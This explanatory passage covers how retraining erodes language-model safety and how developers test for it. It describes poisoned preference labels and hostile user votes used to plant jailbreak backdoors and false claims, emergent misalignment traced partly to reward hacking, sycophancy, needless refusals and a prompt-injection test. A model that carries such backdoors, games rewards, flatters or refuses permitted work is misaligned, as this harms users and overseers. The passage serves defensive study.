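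Other abilities can fade in the same way. In one of Kongsilp's experiments, a small customer-service model was trained only on its own successful conversations. About three quarters of these involved airlines, where it succeeded most often. Its success rate on telecom tasks, which were not included in the training, fell from 32% to 10% in 30 days.

### Why refusals are easy to lose

One explanation is that safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer. A model usually refuses after starting with "I'm sorry" and helps after starting with "Sure". Ordinary training data consists almost entirely of helpful answers, so retraining on it can make a helpful start more likely even when the request is harmful. For example, if a model starts helpfully on 5% of harmful requests and retraining multiplies the odds by ten, it will start helpfully on 34% of them. *SafeAnchor* (2026) reviews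 this explanation alongside another, that further training pulls a model back towards the behaviour it had after pretraining, and does so more strongly in larger models.

In either case, the model may still recognise a harmful request. The audio study found that training suppressed refusals but left the model's internal detection of harm intact. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly proposes that harmless training disrupts the connection between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. This would explain why refusals are easy to lose and why developers can recover them.

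Earlier researchers found that a single direction in a model's internal activity controlled refusal in 13 open models. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that checking whether this direction has survived retraining is not a reliable substitute for testing the model's answers. One way of training Mistral left the direction almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity of 0.976 to the original, but the model complied with 46.7% of harmful requests. The model complied with 1.0% after another kind of training that moved the direction much further, to a similarity of 0.718.

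### Needless refusal

A model that refuses every request would pass any test of whether it complies with harmful ones. Developers therefore also measure needless refusals, usually with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

Retraining a model to refuse fewer harmless requests can make it comply with more harmful ones, and vice versa. Suppose a model gives every request a danger score and refuses those above a threshold. Harmless requests that sound dangerous have an average score of 0, harmful ones have an average of 2, and the scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. With the threshold at 1, the model refuses 16% of the harmless requests and complies with 16% of the harmful ones. Raising the threshold to 2 cuts refusals of harmless requests to 2% but raises compliance with harmful ones to 50%. To reduce both errors, training has to move the two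 groups' scores further apart. If harmful requests averaged 4 and the threshold were 2, both error rates would be 2%.

Llama-3-8B's results look like a shift in the threshold. When converted to this scale, the two groups of requests were 1.0 standard deviation apart before training on the three tasks and 1.6 afterwards. The model was no worse at telling them apart, but it had become more likely to answer both. The conversion is rough because the two groups come from different test sets and a model can fail to refuse without giving a harmful answer.

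Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) argues that harmful training prompts also contain harmless words, and that the model learns to refuse in response to those words too. If many of the violent requests in the training data include the word "kill", the model may refuse to tell a tenant how to kill the mould in his bathroom. The study reports a better balance between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones when safety training takes these triggers into account.

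User feedback is a poor guide to which refusals to remove. In the user study *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), direct refusals drew the most negative reactions, and partial help drew the least negative among the alternatives to full compliance. How the chatbot responded explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found a reply, while the user's intent explained 0.04%. A thumbs-down on a refusal is therefore weak evidence about whether the model should have refused, and a developer who trains on these ratings will remove proper refusals along with needless ones.

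*WildReward* (2026), which builds reward models from users' reactions in real chats, includes a step that separates complaints about needless refusals from complaints about justified ones. A language model checks whether the chatbot refused and, if so, whether the request was harmful. A developer could then act only on complaints about needless refusals, although the checker's mistakes would pass into the training data.

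### Narrow training and broad misconduct

Retraining can also change more than how a model handles dangerous requests. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported an effect they called emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o to answer ordinary programming requests with code that contained hidden security flaws, and the model then behaved harmfully in response to prompts unrelated to code. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes later work that produced the same effect through reinforcement learning and by training on incorrect advice in other fields.

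*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes emergent misalignment from the loss of refusals. A model that has lost its refusals complies with harmful requests, while an emergently misaligned model can misbehave even when the request is harmless. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

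Researchers disagree about how common this effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites studies that found it across model families and sizes, but *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) produced the effect but found it highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. The disagreement matters less to a company with a very large model, because larger models have tended to show the effect more strongly.

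The cause is also unsettled. The survey describes a feature inside the model that researchers named a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the model misbehave and weakening it suppressed the misbehaviour, which suggests that narrow training had activated a character the model could already play. The model's state before narrow training also matters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could use a model's internal activity on particular questions before that training to predict how well aligned its answers to them would be afterwards.

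A batch of bad labels could therefore harm the model's behaviour on subjects the labels don't cover. If a mistake in the guidelines leads annotators to prefer legal answers with invented deadlines, the policy might invent more deadlines and also start giving careless medical or financial advice. The experiments probably overstate this risk for a normal retraining round, because Betley and colleagues' training set consisted of flawed code, whereas a bad batch of labels is usually a small part of a much larger and mostly sound dataset. A flaw in the reward that the policy can exploit repeatedly is more worrying. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues that traced emergent misalignment to reward hacking in production reinforcement learning.

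Training less can prevent much of the misalignment that comes from retraining a model on a narrow task. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that models mastered the task before they became misaligned. Stopping early avoided the misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of the task performance. Lowering the learning rate, an option for developers who cannot inspect intermediate versions, removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance.

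Repairing a model afterwards is less dependable. In *An Emergent Mirage*, a small number of good examples at first seemed to fix the model almost immediately, but the researchers traced most of this effect to differences in response length. When they evened out the lengths, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment, so a repair in one round might not survive the next. Steering, which adjusts the model's internal activity while it answers, still left 20.8% to 24.2% of the financially trained Llama's answers misaligned, down from 40.7%.

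Another defence, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to behave badly to the training prompts, so that the model associates the bad examples with that instruction and behaves normally without it. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared it in GPT-4.1 with mixing in other examples. Examples in which a model describes itself worked better than either inoculation or ordinary harmless examples. They cost more, since making them a third of the training data means adding 50% more examples, while inoculation adds none. Inoculation can also leave the bad behaviour in place for prompts that resemble the training instruction. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide the problem in this way. (The next section covers how developers test a model before release.)

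### Poisoned labels from annotators

Bad labels can also be deliberate. A paid annotator can submit them, and so can a user whose votes enter the training data. (Earlier sections covered annotators who choose badly on purpose and the theory of hostile pickers.)

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a dishonest annotator by altering part of Anthropic's early harmlessness data. They aimed to create a backdoor that makes the model follow harmful instructions when a prompt contains a secret word and behave normally otherwise. When the word was present, poisoning 0.5% of the labels reduced the reward model's accuracy at scoring the safer answer higher from 75% to 44%, and poisoning 4% reduced it to about 30%. Accuracy on ordinary prompts did not fall even with 10% poisoned, so a standard test would have missed the backdoor.

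The chatbot trained against that reward model was much harder to corrupt. In models of up to 13 billion parameters, the backdoor survived the whole training process only when about 5% of the labels were poisoned (roughly 2,100 in this dataset), although a smaller share was enough if training ran for longer or the attack covered a single harmful topic. The result also assumes that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts when training the policy, so new prompts should make the attack harder.

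Attackers can do more damage with fewer altered labels if they choose the labels carefully. *SAFER* (2025) reversed between 0.5% and 5% of preference labels, selected for their influence on a reward model's judgement of safety. The reward models became substantially worse at judging safety but could still judge ordinary chat well. The experiment tested only reward models, which Rando and Tramèr had found to be the easier target.

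Requiring several annotators per pair would help against a few dishonest ones. If 5% of labels are hostile and three randomly assigned annotators judge each pair, hostile labels form a majority on only 0.7% of pairs. That is well below the 5% that Rando and Tramèr's attack needed to affect the finished chatbot, but above the 0.5% that damaged the reward model. A cheaper precaution is to stop annotators from judging answers to their own prompts, since the simulated attacker needed to control both the prompt and the label.

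### Votes by ordinary users

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether an ordinary user could change a model for everyone using only prompts and votes, without writing the model's answers or editing the training data. They worked mainly with Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and trained it with KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad. In the main experiments, 200 of 2,000 training examples were hostile.

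The table shows how often the model chose or produced the attacker's version, in percent.

| What the votes promoted | Two-option questions | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| A false claim about an invented animal | 65 | little or no effect |
| False financial news | 81 | little or no effect |
| Insecure code | 53 | 60 |

The starting rate was about 5% for the invented animal. It was 34% for the financial news, because the model was already unreliable on such questions. Scores on a general knowledge test barely moved, so that test would not have exposed the attack.

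The weak results for open-ended answers matter because people rarely ask a chatbot to pick between two statements. The researchers needed 5,000 hostile examples out of 10,000 to get false claims into open answers, and even then only 16% of answers contained them. Insecure code was easier to produce, probably because the model could already write it and the votes only had to make it more likely. With DPO instead of KTO, the reported effects on false claims were 11% for two-option questions and 5% for open answers. The effect on two-option questions is much smaller than with KTO, although Hillel and colleagues call the DPO and KTO results comparable.

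In their most troubling result, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time when 100 hostile examples were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones. If the attack's success depends on the number of hostile votes rather than their share, a large company's volume of feedback gives it little protection. Rando and Tramèr's 5% would mean 70,000 labels in a dataset the size of the one Meta collected for Llama 2, which is too many for one dishonest annotator, but a single user could cast 100 votes.

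Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary feedback fails to cancel hostile votes because it is about other subjects. If so, popular subjects should be safer. Thousands of tenants vote on answers about deposits, and many would reject a false claim. But an obscure company or a rarely used software library may attract no honest votes. The experiment couldn't test this because its ordinary feedback came from a public dataset, not real users.

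The researchers also measured only general knowledge and the behaviour that the votes promoted. Emergent misalignment first appeared in a model trained on insecure code, so a developer who found such votes in its data would have reason to check the model's conduct on other subjects.

### Replaying safety examples

The most common way to keep a model refusing harmful requests after retraining is to mix safety examples into every round. Qi and colleagues tested this when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca data. Adding 250 examples of refusals lowered the harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, but adding 1,000 left it at 22.1%, far above the original model's 5.5%.

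Ruellan and Benavides-Prado got much stronger results, at a price. For each task, they mixed the 5,000 task examples with 500 safety examples, of which 350 were harmful requests with refusals and 150 were harmless requests with helpful answers. The model could learn from these in two ways:

loss = task loss + β × (imitation loss on the safety examples) + α × (squared distance from the old model's scores on them)

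The imitation term trains the model to give the supplied answers. The distance term, called distillation, trains it to keep the old model's scores for each possible next token. The table shows the results in percent after all three tasks, averaged over three task orders.

| Training | Mistral: harmful requests answered | Mistral: harmless requests refused | Llama: harmful requests answered | Llama: harmless requests refused |
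|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
| Tasks only | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
| Tasks and imitation | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
| Tasks and distillation | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 |
| Tasks and both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 72.3 |

Imitation almost eliminated harmful answers, but Mistral then refused two thirds of the harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Llama already refused most of these. On an easier set of harmless requests, Llama's refusal rate rose from 4.8% to 24.9% with imitation but was 4.5% with distillation.

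Distillation preserves the old model's behaviour, including its faults, so it would not have fixed Mistral's tendency to answer harmful requests or Llama's tendency to refuse harmless ones. It suits developers who are happy with a model's refusals and want to teach it something else.

Scores on the three tasks were similar under every method, so a developer who tracked only those scores would have noticed neither problem. Developers have some control over both problems through the mix of safety examples. When the share of harmless requests in that mix was 50% instead of 30%, Mistral's needless refusals fell by 11 to 15 points and its harmful answers rose by 1 to 6 points. The researchers tried this with only two task orders, and their harmful test requests were all direct, without the tricks people use to get round refusals.

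### Limiting distance from the old model

A KL penalty also keeps a model close to its predecessor, but only on the prompts used in training. If a training round contains no dangerous requests, the penalty does not measure changes in how the model answers them. The developer could fix this by adding such requests to the prompts used to compute the penalty.

A strong penalty can also block the changes that the developer wants. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) found that a KL penalty reduced emergent misalignment but prevented the model from learning some tasks, and concluded that mixing in safe examples worked best overall. *RefusalGuard*, which protects the internal features involved in refusal, also lowered accuracy on school mathematics in one test with harmful training data, from 72.5% with ordinary training to 63.5%.

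Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) argue in *Learning to Stay Safe* that this trade-off is avoidable. Their method estimates during training how risky the model is becoming and restricts updates more when the risk is higher, so it need not constantly limit harmless learning. They report that models with 3 to 8 billion parameters stayed safe and remained competitive on their tasks. The method depends on the risk estimate, which would have to cover kinds of harm that the developer did not foresee.

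### Restricting what users can change

Filtering removes openly harmful training data if the filter is good enough. Training on 100 harmful requests and answers collected by Qi and colleagues was enough to destroy GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. OpenAI's moderation tool at the time flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers, while GPT-4, used as a judge, flagged every example. But none of the filters, including GPT-4, flagged another set of ten examples that contained nothing openly harmful and weakened refusals almost as much. Filters also leave in ordinary harmless data, which weakens refusals too.

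Capping the number of votes accepted from each user limits how much one person can influence retraining. If someone casts 100 hostile votes and the developer accepts at most five per user in each round, 95 of them have no effect. The attacker would need 20 accounts to get all 100 counted, so the cap's strength depends on how well the developer checks new accounts. The cap also discards some feedback from the most active honest users. Hillel and colleagues tested no defences, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Removing near-duplicate conversations, which developers already do to save on labels, should also limit repeated votes for the same claim.

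A developer can keep user data out of safety training altogether. Users' votes would influence tone, length and layout, while trained annotators would supply every label about dangerous requests. This would stop users from voting directly against proper refusals or for harmful answers. But votes for a friendlier tone could still weaken refusals, because the same parameters produce both. Training on code and science questions weakened Llama's refusals even though the data contained no safety examples. Training a Meta model to earn heart reactions lowered its safety scores despite a separate safety reward. The developer would still need to replay safety examples in any round that included user data, and to measure both harmful answers and needless refusals afterwards.

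## Checking a retrained model before and after release

A developer needs to check a retrained policy against evidence that played no part in training. The developer can't rely on the reward model's scores, because training has pushed the policy towards whatever earns high scores. Meta treats a very high reward-model win rate as a warning for this reason. The training labels aren't reliable evidence either, because the policy has learned the mistakes in them along with the good judgements.

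### Tests before release

Developers first check a retrained policy against held-out labels. People who labelled none of the training data compare the old and new policies' answers to fresh prompts. This catches a policy that has learned the quirks of one reward model or one group of annotators. Small improvements take many comparisons to confirm. A developer needs about 4,900 to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true win rate of 52% from an even split, with a 5% false-alarm rate. Held-out labels miss any bias that the new annotators share with those who labelled the training data, such as a preference for confident answers.

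A regression test runs the same prompts on every version of a model and applies the same pass rule. For the deposit question, the rule might fail any answer that states a deadline without knowing where the tenant lives. *Alteron* (2026) describes such a tool for text classifiers, which are simpler than chatbots. Over nine datasets and three updates, the tool flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release.

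One overall score can hide such losses. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual comparison of Claude models on coding tasks. Database and login functions stayed stable from version to version, but tasks with structured data often broke. Some changes are noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou in which answers from the same version disagreed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. Running the old version twice shows how many answers change without any update.

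Regression tests catch the return of known faults but miss new ones. They can also overstate the new model's improvement. Suppose two equally good models each fail on a tenth of all prompts, and their failures are unrelated. On a test made of the first model's failures, the first model would score 0% and the second 90%. OpenAI builds its main safety test set around cases that its existing models handled badly. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also says that earlier models score poorly on one set of jailbreaks because the prompts were designed to defeat them. Adding prompts chosen without regard to any model's failures would make the comparison fairer.

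Other tests check for known side effects. A sycophancy test can ask a question twice, once neutrally and once after the user states a wrong belief, and count how often the answer changes. Similar tests count harmful answers and needless refusals. These tests catch the side effects that developers thought to look for, but Williams and colleagues' models passed standard sycophancy tests while manipulating a small group of users. Some faults appear only in long conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) describes tests in which simulated users hold extended chats about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and graders check every reply.

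Experts who use the model informally, in sessions OpenAI calls "vibe checks", can notice faults that nobody wrote a test for. These sessions are poor at finding rare faults, since someone who tries 200 conversations has a 2% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in one in 10,000. Developers can also easily overrule the experts' impressions, as OpenAI did before the GPT-4o update.

Adversarial testing, by people or models, finds failures that ordinary use rarely reveals, but the result depends on how hard the attacker tries. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 15 independent attempts have a 14% chance of at least one success. The security company Gray Swan tested GPT-6 Astra with 1,810 attacks that hide malicious instructions in material an AI agent reads. OpenAI reports an estimated attack success rate of 8.5% with 15 attempts per scenario, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6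 Sol. Tests like this don't detect harm that ordinary users ask for or enjoy.

A model can still have failures that testing did not find. After 300 random tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. Similarly, Astra never attacked the planted targets in a cyber test, but OpenAI's card cautions that the test covered only two kinds of target.

### How many conversations a rare harm takes to detect

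An A/B test on a small share of users catches problems that depend on real people and their requests, if the test is large enough.

Suppose a harmful answer occurs in 1 of 10,000 conversations with the old version and 2 of 10,000 with the new one. Assume that both versions get equal numbers of conversations, that the conversations are independent and that the developer recognises every harmful answer. The developer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The number of conversations needed for each version is approximately

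n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. This comes to about 235,000 per version, or 470,000 in all. The old version would produce about 24 harmful answers and the new one about 47. The table shows how the number changes with the question.

| Rise to detect | Chance of detecting it | Conversations per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 in 10,000 | 80% | 235,000 |
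| 1 to 2 in 10,000 | 90% | 315,000 |
| 1 to 1.5 in 10,000 | 80% | 785,000 |
| 10% to 20%, on deliberately hard prompts | 80% | 200 |

The last row shows why developers collect hard prompts, but results on those prompts do not measure how often the harm occurs in ordinary use.

With a million conversations a day, a test would need 24 days if each version got 1% of traffic, and less than three if each got 10%. Real tests need more conversations, because those with the same user are not independent and because nobody can read all 470,000. Suppose software flags 80% of harmful answers and one harmless conversation in a thousand. If people review every flagged conversation and judge it correctly, the test needs about 294,000 conversations per version, and they have roughly 660 to read. If the developer only counts the flags, the test needs about 2.75 million per version, because false alarms make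 the difference between versions harder to detect.

OpenAI warns in its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) that its A/B measurements of bad responses in sensitive conversations have wide error bars, because such responses are extremely rare and the tests fairly small. Rare events can still involve many people. EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in a given week. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people.

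A larger sample does not help if the test measures only approval or ends before the harm appears.

### Staged release, monitoring and rollback

In a staged release, the developer might move from 1% of users to 10% and then to everyone, pausing at each stage. If the retrained model gives 2 harmful answers per 10,000 conversations and users have a million conversations a day, an immediate full release would produce 200 harmful answers a day, while the 1% stage would produce two. But the old version would have produced one in the same traffic, so a few days would be too short to tell the versions apart. Staging is therefore better at limiting the damage from common or obvious faults than at revealing rare ones.

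Developers continue to measure a model after release, when they have far more data. This monitoring can catch faults that arise only in real use, such as a new way of getting round refusals, but it misses whatever its software and reviewers do not recognise. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes written guides to desired and undesired behaviour, which the company uses to track models before and after deployment. A developer also has to decide in advance which result triggers a rollback and who can order it.

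OpenAI recognised the problem with the GPT-4o update two days after finishing the rollout. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and the next day it began rolling back the update. Changing the prompt is quicker than replacing a model, but it leaves the retrained parameters in place.

Rolling back restores the old model but doesn't undo the effects of advice people have already followed. Conversations and votes from the faulty version also remain in the collected data. Unless the developer removes them, the next round of training may include users' approval of the behaviour that caused the withdrawal.

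### Slow drift and fixed references

If each new version has to match only the previous one, small losses can add up undetected, a problem drug regulators call bio-creep. If ten updates each lower accuracy by 0.8 points and the test can't detect a loss under 1 point, every update passes, but the final model is 8 points less accurate than the original.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated repeated updates to diagnostic software. Their test allowed an update to be up to 5 points worse on one measure if it was better on another. Each proposed update was 2.5 points worse at either detecting illness or clearing healthy people and 1.25 points better at the other, and the measure that got worse alternated between updates. Every two updates therefore lowered each measure by 1.25 points. When the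 test compared each proposal only with the latest approved version, both measures ended significantly below where they had started.

Comparing each update with the original version stops the software from falling far below the original, but this test becomes too lenient once the software has improved. In another simulation, where proposed updates first improved and then alternately declined and recovered, this rule did little better than approving everything. Feng and colleagues' safer, stricter rules required an update to be acceptable against every earlier approved version, but in that simulation, comparing each update only with the latest version gave the best average performance. A chatbot developer could keep both an old version and the best earlier version running, and test each new version against both.

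Having people judge an old version again also shows whether the judges have changed. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of models that never changed. Voters could choose the better answer, call a tie or reject both. In the 14 pairs that voters saw often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of votes rejecting both answers rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. It also rose among votes from the same voter, though the study identified voters by network address, which several people can share. The stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change in 2024.

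A developer who asks annotators whether an answer is acceptable could therefore see the acceptance rate fall for a model that has not changed. If rejections of the retrained model rise from 15% to 19% and rejections of an unchanged reference model rise by the same amount, the annotators have probably become stricter. Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly trend from other unchanged models and subtracted it, which reduced the average rise in rejections from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

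Replacing an AI judge can cause a much larger jump. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), researchers told two versions of Claude Opus that a conference accepts about 30% of submissions, and had each review the same 24 papers. Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of them and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. A developer who upgrades the judge has to rescore the old model's answers before comparing them with the new model's.

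How GPT-5.1 Instant scored on OpenAI's offline safety tests depends on which earlier version it is compared with. It did better than the August 2025 version of GPT-5 Instant in every category, but slightly worse than the October version on sexual content, violent content, mental health and emotional reliance. The baselines in later cards are less stable. OpenAI notes in the GPT-5.3 card that its figures for earlier models come from their latest versions, which may differ from the ones it first released. According to the Astra card, scores from older cards are generally not comparable because the tests and graders have changed. Readers therefore can't trace slow drift by comparing scores across the published cards.

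### What developers say they do

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. Before that, only its safety evaluations could block a launch directly, and they focused mainly on harm by malicious users. OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let some volunteers try certain models early and to publish known limitations with each update. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* points out that OpenAI did not test for sycophancy before the April release, despite its earlier public commitment to "rigorous measurement".

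Later documents do report sycophancy results. *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes OpenAI's GPT-5 card, which says the score on a fixed sycophancy test fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports markedly less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6, along with a few minor regressions. On one set of cybersecurity-related coding requests, the new model refused malicious requests much more reliably but also refused more harmless ones.

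A known regression does not always stop a release. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant although it did worse than GPT-5.2 Instant in offline tests on sexual content and self-harm. The company relied on safeguards outside the model for sexual content. Online tests had shown no increase in bad responses on self-harm, and OpenAI said it would investigate why the online and offline results disagreed. The release is compatible with OpenAI's promise to consider behaviour before launch, but neither the GPT-5.3 Instant card nor the GPT-5.1 card specifies how large a regression would block a release, so outsiders can't tell whether the company applied a fixed rule or made a judgement each time.

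For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it widely. It also simulated the model's use on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers produced nearly all these figures themselves. Gray Swan's attacks are a partial exception because Gray Swan is an outside company, but OpenAI chose to publish the result. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator thezvi complains that outside testers had only days to test Anthropic's model, and that most of its system card consists of Claude evaluating Claude. Published system cards are good evidence of which tests a developer says it ran, but much weaker evidence that those tests were sufficient.

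### Feedback loops under the EU AI Act

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". They must also take suitable measures against any such feedback loops. For example, a recruitment tool could create a loop if it keeps training on which candidates recruiters picked from its shortlists. The article doesn't set a numerical limit or prescribe a particular test.

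Before a high-risk system reaches the market, it must be checked against the requirements of the EU AI Act in a conformity assessment. A substantial modification requires a new assessment under Article 43(4). Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee in the first assessment and that affects compliance, or a change to the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. Under Article 25, another company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. Providers must also monitor systems after release, partly so that they can deal quickly with risks from continued learning (European Commission, *Recital 155*).

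None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Most of the generative models described so far fall outside Article 15(4). A general chatbot, an image generator or a social character is not high-risk merely because it retrains on users' choices. The chatbot that advises the tenant is probably outside too, since Annex III covers AI that assists courts, not AI that helps the public with disputes. A provider who decides that a system for an Annex III use is not high-risk must document that assessment, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III*. The Act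 also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, according to ETO's copy.

Providers of the largest general-purpose models have separate duties under Article 55, including adversarial testing and reporting serious incidents, but that article does not mention feedback loops. Even for a high-risk system, it is unclear whether periodic retraining counts as continuing to learn. Recital 12 describes adaptiveness as self-learning that lets a system change while in use. A provider could argue that a model whose parameters stay fixed between releases does not learn in this way, and that each retrained version falls under the rules on modification instead.
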